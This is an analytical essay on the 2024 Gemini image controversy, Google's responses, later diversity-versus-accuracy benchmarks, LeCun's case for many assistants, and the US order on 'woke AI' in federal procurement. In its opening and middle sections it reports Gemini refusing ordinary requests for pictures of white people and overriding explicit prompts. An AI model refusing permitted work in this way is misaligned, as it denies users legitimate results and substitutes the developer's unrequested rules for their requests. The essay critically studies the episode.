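Many conservatives, and some others, accused Google of bias against white people. The best evidence for this is that Gemini refused explicit requests for images of white people. The Post's successful requests for an engineer and a teacher don't refute the accusation, because those prompts didn't mention race. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises The New York Times for turning the story into one about people of colour unfairly portrayed as Nazis, when Gemini had refused to draw white people.

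Robertson made a different charge, that such pictures erase past discrimination. The first woman in the US Senate, who served in 1922, was white. A picture of a Black woman as a senator in the 1800s hides that the country kept people like her out. Someone who learned history from these pictures might not understand why the civil rights movement was needed. This charge doesn't depend on any hostility to white people, and someone who strongly supports diversity in pictures of the present can make it.

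Raghavan, replying for Google, wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group or to produce inaccurate historical pictures. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor report, agreed that nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman, and called the episode a failed attempt to reduce bias. In a talk reported in Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" but said it was applied "too bluntly".

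Others found this too generous. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Google was sacrificing its mission because it feared bad press, and wanted Pichai removed. He quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that Gemini was behaving "exactly as instructed", since asking for Vikings is an ordinary use of an image generator and the result was predictable.

Silver and Raghavan could both be right, because a company can intend a rule without intending all its consequences. Google's intentions still don't excuse its failure to check the results, and Google founder Sergey Brin agreed with the critics about that failure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, reported Brin saying that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly because of "not thorough testing". Brin also said that the company didn't know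 why its model leaned left in many cases, and that this wasn't intentional.

Brin's remark and the launch announcement's claim of extensive adversarial testing could both be true, because Google described that testing as a search for harmful and problematic content. Testers looking for gore and pornography might never have tried a prompt such as "Founding Fathers".

Pichai returned to the subject in a May interview with Bloomberg. Business Insider's *Google CEO responds to 'woke AI' criticisms after Gemini debacle* (2024) reports his explanation that people all over the world ask for pictures of teachers or doctors, and that Google "overapplied" its attempt to serve them, including in cases where it should never have applied. This explains the images of soldiers but not why Gemini refused to draw a white family.

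### The return of pictures of people

Hassabis had expected the feature back within weeks, but it took six months. Meanwhile, Google published guidelines for how Gemini should behave, as Axios reported in July in *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). According to Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*, the app should follow its user's directions within limits and not convey any particular opinion unless the user asks for one. Google's document links to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* as an example of its research, but doesn't adopt the paper's four-party view of alignment.

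On 28 August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new model, Imagen 3. At first, they would be available only to paying subscribers and in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, and none of these restrictions concerns ethnicity or history.

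Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles, much as Pichai had promised. It stressed that users remain in control because they can ask for changes if the first picture isn't what they wanted, but it did not reveal what range of people Gemini would now draw for an open-ended prompt. Asking for changes helps someone who wanted a white veterinarian but didn't say so, if Gemini doesn't refuse the second request. But when a user types "a doctor" and accepts the first picture, Google's choices still determine the doctor's traits.

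### Where the episode fits in DeepMind's scheme

Gabriel and Keeling didn't apply their list of eight failures to Gemini. The two failures on the list that most plausibly describe the Gemini images are harm that benefits no one and a social goal pursued at the user's expense.

The picture of 1943 soldiers is the easier case. It harmed the user, who got a false picture, and anyone else who believed it, and it would harm society if it spread. It's hard to find anyone who gained. Black and Asian people don't benefit from being shown in Nazi uniform, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the controversy set off a $90 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

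If the test is which party the assistant actually favours, the refusals also belong under harm that benefits no one. They look more like a social goal pursued at the user's expense, because Gemini's messages mentioned stereotypes and fairness. But refusing to draw a white family while drawing a Black one doesn't protect anybody from stereotypes, and a failed attempt to help society doesn't count as favouring it.

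Someone who judges by aims would disagree. If Thompson is right that Google acted out of fear of bad press, they might even say that Google favoured itself. But Gabriel and Keeling's definition concerns which party is favoured at another's expense, which depends more on results than on motives.

The case is different when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog. Society may well benefit when pictures of ordinary life include more kinds of people, and a user who wants a particular kind of person can usually get one by adding a word to the prompt. That inconvenience doesn't seem disproportionate as long as the added word works, but in February 2024 Gemini often failed to produce what users asked for when they added the word "white".

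## Tests and proposals since Gemini: one model or many

Raghavan's rule requires one system to vary the people in a picture when the request leaves their traits open, and to depict those traits accurately when the request or its context determines them. Gemini varied people at the expense of accuracy. Several teams have since tested whether a single system can do both.

### History with a diversity instruction added

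In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces factual accuracy. They tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion but not Gemini, because Google had stopped it from generating images of people. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. For each case, GPT-4o used Wikipedia articles to record which racial groups or genders had been present. Two people checked 130 of these answers and judged about 93 percent of them correct.

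The researchers asked each model for faces of the people in question, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two diversity instructions added. One instruction asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups. The other was a vaguer clause about whether anyone could have been a participant, regardless of skin colour or gender. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

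The main score gives a picture credit for each group it correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose a model draws the signers of the Declaration of Independence as white, Black and East Asian men. The picture wrongly includes two of the seven racial groups, so it scores five sevenths, or 71 percent.

The instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 11.03 percent, and DALL·E 3 lost more than Stable Diffusion did. These are DALL·E 3's results on race, with a range where the two instructions gave different scores:

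| What DALL·E 3 received | Accuracy | Groups wrong, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | about 2.5 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | about 3 |
| Diversity instruction and "think step by step" | 62.9–64.8% | about 2.5 |
| Diversity instruction and retrieved facts | 68.6–69.5% | about 2.2 |

DALL·E 3 did badly even with the plain prompt, so the instruction made an existing problem worse. The instruction made the picture more diverse but less accurate in about a third of the race cases, and in another fifth it added diversity without reducing accuracy.

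Asking a language model to think step by step before writing the prompt recovered most of the loss on race but did little for gender. The model could correctly state that only men took part in an event and then, because it had been instructed to diversify, start planning how to change that.

Retrieving facts first worked better. The system searched Wikipedia for who had taken part, and a language model turned the results into drawing instructions. DALL·E 3 then did better on race than it had with the plain prompt, even with the diversity instruction still in place. The test favors this method, however, because the researchers had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the answer key. An image that is wrong about two of seven racial groups could also still show a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform.

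### Scoring both errors at once

DoFaiR covers only historical events, so it would not penalize a model that drew every modern CEO as a white man. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a test designed to catch that error as well. Of its 60 prompts, 20 leave people's traits open ("CEO", "farmer"), 20 fix their gender ("pope", "nun") and 20 fix their race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). Nine models drew 100 pictures for each prompt, and another AI model, LLaVA, labelled the people in them.

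The scoring uses two measures from search engines. Precision is the share of the groups a model drew that belong in the picture, so over-diversification lowers it. Recall is the share of the groups belonging in the picture that the model drew, so under-diversification lowers it. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum.

The gender answer key for "CEO" lists men and women. A model that draws only men has a precision of 1, because the one group it drew is on the list, and a recall of 0.5, because the list has two groups. For "pope", the key lists only men, so a model that draws both men and women has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. In both cases, F1 is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

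So the score counts a female pope and an all-male set of CEOs as equally bad, a value judgement that plenty of people would reject. Some might object more to the female pope because every picture of one is false, while no single picture of a male CEO is. Others might care more about the CEOs because far more people ask for pictures of business leaders than of popes. The formulas also compare lists of groups without setting a target for how many of the CEOs should be women, so they don't determine which range a model should draw.

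Nearly all the models had high precision, and many had poor recall. DALL·E 3, the Stable Diffusion and Flux models and Google's Imagen 3 all under-diversified. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, over-diversified more than the others, but it also drew the widest range for open-ended prompts and so had the best F1 of the nine. A company that judged its model by F1 alone could therefore release one that over-diversifies, as Gemini did, and believe it was the best available.

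Friedrich and colleagues then tried three repairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5:

- **Random steering.** The system pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt.
- **Steering with context.** Llama 3, a language model, first completes a sentence about the gender and descent of, say, a samurai. It does this several times, and the majority answer decides which traits the system may vary.
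- **Rewriting with context.** Llama 3 does the same, but the system writes the answer into the prompt.

Random steering over-diversified, as expected. Rewriting with context had the best precision, recall and F1 of the three methods, and beat Firefly on every measure. Outsiders blamed this kind of hidden rewriting for Gemini's pictures. It did best here because a language model first identified what the prompt had already settled.

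DivBench is small, though. It uses a model to label gender and has only four racial categories, one of which is "Western". Some of its expected answers are odd. The published list of prompts with a fixed race includes "olympic medal winner", which describes people of every race. "President of the United States" counts as male because no woman has held the office, which is right for past presidents but questionable for an imaginary one.

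### Google's newer models

Google used Imagen 3 when it let Gemini draw people again in August 2024. On DivBench, the model's main fault was too little diversity, the opposite of the fault that had embarrassed the company. A later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana), had a similar fault. Balestri found that it drew almost only white people when given four prompts that ought to mean the same thing: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Software labelled 93.7 percent of the people in the model's 1,600 pictures as women, and nobody as Black or Asian.

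OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated 38 Black people and 6 Asian people in the same number of pictures. The gender it depicted depended on the prompt's wording more than any user could guess. "A human being" produced a man 99 percent of the time, and "someone" produced a woman 73 percent of the time.

The label "white" in these figures hides that Nano Banana's people had darker and more varied skin than GPT Image's. Balestri also used Google's developer service, and the Gemini app may handle prompts differently. Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page now names that newer model as the best image generator in the app. Still, 1,600 requests for "a person" produced no Black or Asian people, which gives no sign that Google was still overdoing diversity.

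Rewriting the prompt doesn't help if the new text leaves out the person's traits, because the image model then fills them in. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times in 2024, the longer, rewritten prompts described suits and skylines but never mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. All 20 pictures showed a young white man.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, try to correct that habit inside the image model. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced a single layer's output with its output for a different prompt, and measured how far the picture moved towards the second prompt's picture. A small number of layers accounted for most of the change. Their method adjusts only those layers, during part of the image generation process, and needs no retraining. In tests on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, it produced more varied people while the pictures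 still matched their prompts. But the researchers concentrated on prompts about occupations, which are mostly open-ended, so the results are weak evidence about how the method would handle prompts for specific historical groups such as Vikings.

A model may not need a special repair to draw a globally balanced mix of faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that Wan2.1, an open model from Alibaba, drew a much more balanced mix than the other models it compared. The researchers couldn't establish which training decisions caused this. They conclude that current designs can achieve such balance when the overall shares of each race and gender are close to the world's.

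Together, the tests suggest that one system can probably vary the appearance of a dog walker without varying that of a pope, provided that some part of the system identifies which details the request already determines. The tests are much less useful for disagreements about values, because every answer key depends on someone having already decided what the picture should show.

### LeCun's case for many assistants

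Yann LeCun drew a different lesson from the Gemini row. LeCun's call for a "free and diverse" set of assistants, like the press, takes up only a couple of sentences in the post that Ars Technica quoted, so some of the premises have to be filled in:

1. People around the world differ in their languages, cultures, values, politics and interests.
2. Assistants influence what people see and believe, much as newspapers do.
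3. No single assistant can reflect all those differences.
4. So people need many assistants, and no one authority should decide which ones exist.

The first premise is plainly true and the second is plausible. A chatbot that answers questions about Stalin and draws pictures for a school presentation does some of what a newspaper and a textbook do. Most of the argument depends on the third premise.

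Having many assistants instead of one would not prevent some of Gemini's mistakes. A progressive assistant and a conservative one should give the same answer about who served in the German army in 1943, because the answer doesn't depend on values. Separate models have each gotten such facts wrong. Baum and Villasenor report that Imagine, the image generator from LeCun's own employer, Meta, drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers. Ars Technica had noticed signs of a similar diversity rule in Imagine two months before the Gemini controversy.

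Competition only helps with faults that competitors don't share. LeCun could argue that a newspaper's rivals catch its errors and that its readers can leave, and this has some force. If Gemini refused someone a picture of a white family, they could get one elsewhere the same afternoon. But a user who switched between Nano Banana and GPT Image 1.5, which come from rival companies, to get away from nearly all-white pictures would have gained almost nothing.

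Separate assistants could also divide people. If vegans and deer hunters each have an assistant that shares their outlook, each group may hear less from the other, as happens with partisan newspapers. This is a fair worry but a weak argument for a single assistant, because one that adapts to every user could separate people even more finely. That separation would also be less visible than the kind newspapers cause, since anyone can see which newspaper a neighbour reads.

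The better objection to the third premise is that users can steer one model. Teachers in Lagos and Oslo can each ask for an image of a classroom in their own city without anybody training two models. Steering also costs less than training, so a community of a few hundred thousand speakers that is unlikely to get an assistant trained from scratch can still write instructions for an existing one.

Steering doesn't help users who type "a nurse" and accept whatever comes back, which may well be what the typical user does. It is also limited because the company decides which instructions the model will follow. When users tried to steer Gemini by adding the word "white", it refused. A second assistant from a company with different rules would have helped those users, while better steering controls owned by Google might not have.

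So LeCun's argument is strongest as an argument about power. With many assistants, no one company's refusals would be final. But any of the assistants could still be inaccurate, and every developer would still have to choose a default.

### The order against "woke AI"

The US government took a third view, that models should be neutral. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025). Its first example is the Gemini pictures, though it doesn't name Google. The order says a major model drew popes, Vikings and America's founders with the wrong race or sex because its training put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy.

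The order's account is harsher than Google's because it describes a developer's priorities, whereas Raghavan described tuning that failed to allow for obvious exceptions. The order's second example is "another" model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups. Fox Business had reported the same behaviour from Gemini in February 2024, so the two examples may well concern the same product.

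The order sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

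A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the breach can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order does not cover private sales, on the grounds that the government should hesitate to regulate them.

Although its examples involve pictures, the order hardly covers them, because it defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses. Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), tells agencies buying image tools to use it "where practicable" when they decide what documents to request. An agency could therefore buy an image generator that drew female popes without clearly violating the order or the guidance.

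The guidance applies the two principles largely through requirements for documentation and user support. Sellers must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can request more, including the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of matching prompts on political topics. They can also ask whether customers are able to add their own instructions. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the wording more even-handed and much less specific.

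Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare two weeks after that deadline, criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. K. Sophie Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to a standard contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The objections included complaints about the "unbiased AI principles".

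The agency gave way on much of this. The final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, drops the list of principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The contractor must still hand over documents about the principles on request, and the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the cuts reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to shut out companies they disliked.

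The Pentagon kept closer to the original. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template wording for tenders and contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its branches may adapt the templates to the risks of each purchase.

### A neutral picture of a nurse

The order's demand for historical accuracy is reasonable. It is close to what Raghavan said Gemini should have done, and hardly anyone defends Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers.

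Neutrality is harder to apply to open-ended prompts. If an agency types "a nurse" to get a picture for a leaflet, the developer still has to choose which range of people the model draws, and keeping the model's defaults is one of the choices. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, which suggests leaving the model alone. Balestri's results give an idea of what that can mean. Google's model showed a "person" as a woman 99 times in 100, while OpenAI's showed a man about two times in three, so the two defaults can't both be neutral.

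The order forbids judgements that developers build in "intentionally". A defender could argue that this excludes a tendency the model picked up from web pictures, but once Google knows that its model draws almost nobody but white women, keeping that tendency is as deliberate as changing it. A rule that depends on intention would also reward companies for not checking their models for such tendencies.

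OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 is a good test of the distinction. Its engineers reweighted the training images to undo the skew from their own filters, deliberately changing how often women appeared. Someone could call either the filtering or the reweighting manipulation, and the order doesn't specify which model would be neutral.

The order's disclosure provision is more useful here than its ban. It lets a developer meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by publishing, for example, the model's standing instructions. If those include a line such as "vary gender and ethnicity when the user doesn't specify them", the agency can object to it or add its own instruction. In February 2024, Gemini's users had to infer the rule from the images it produced, such as those of popes.
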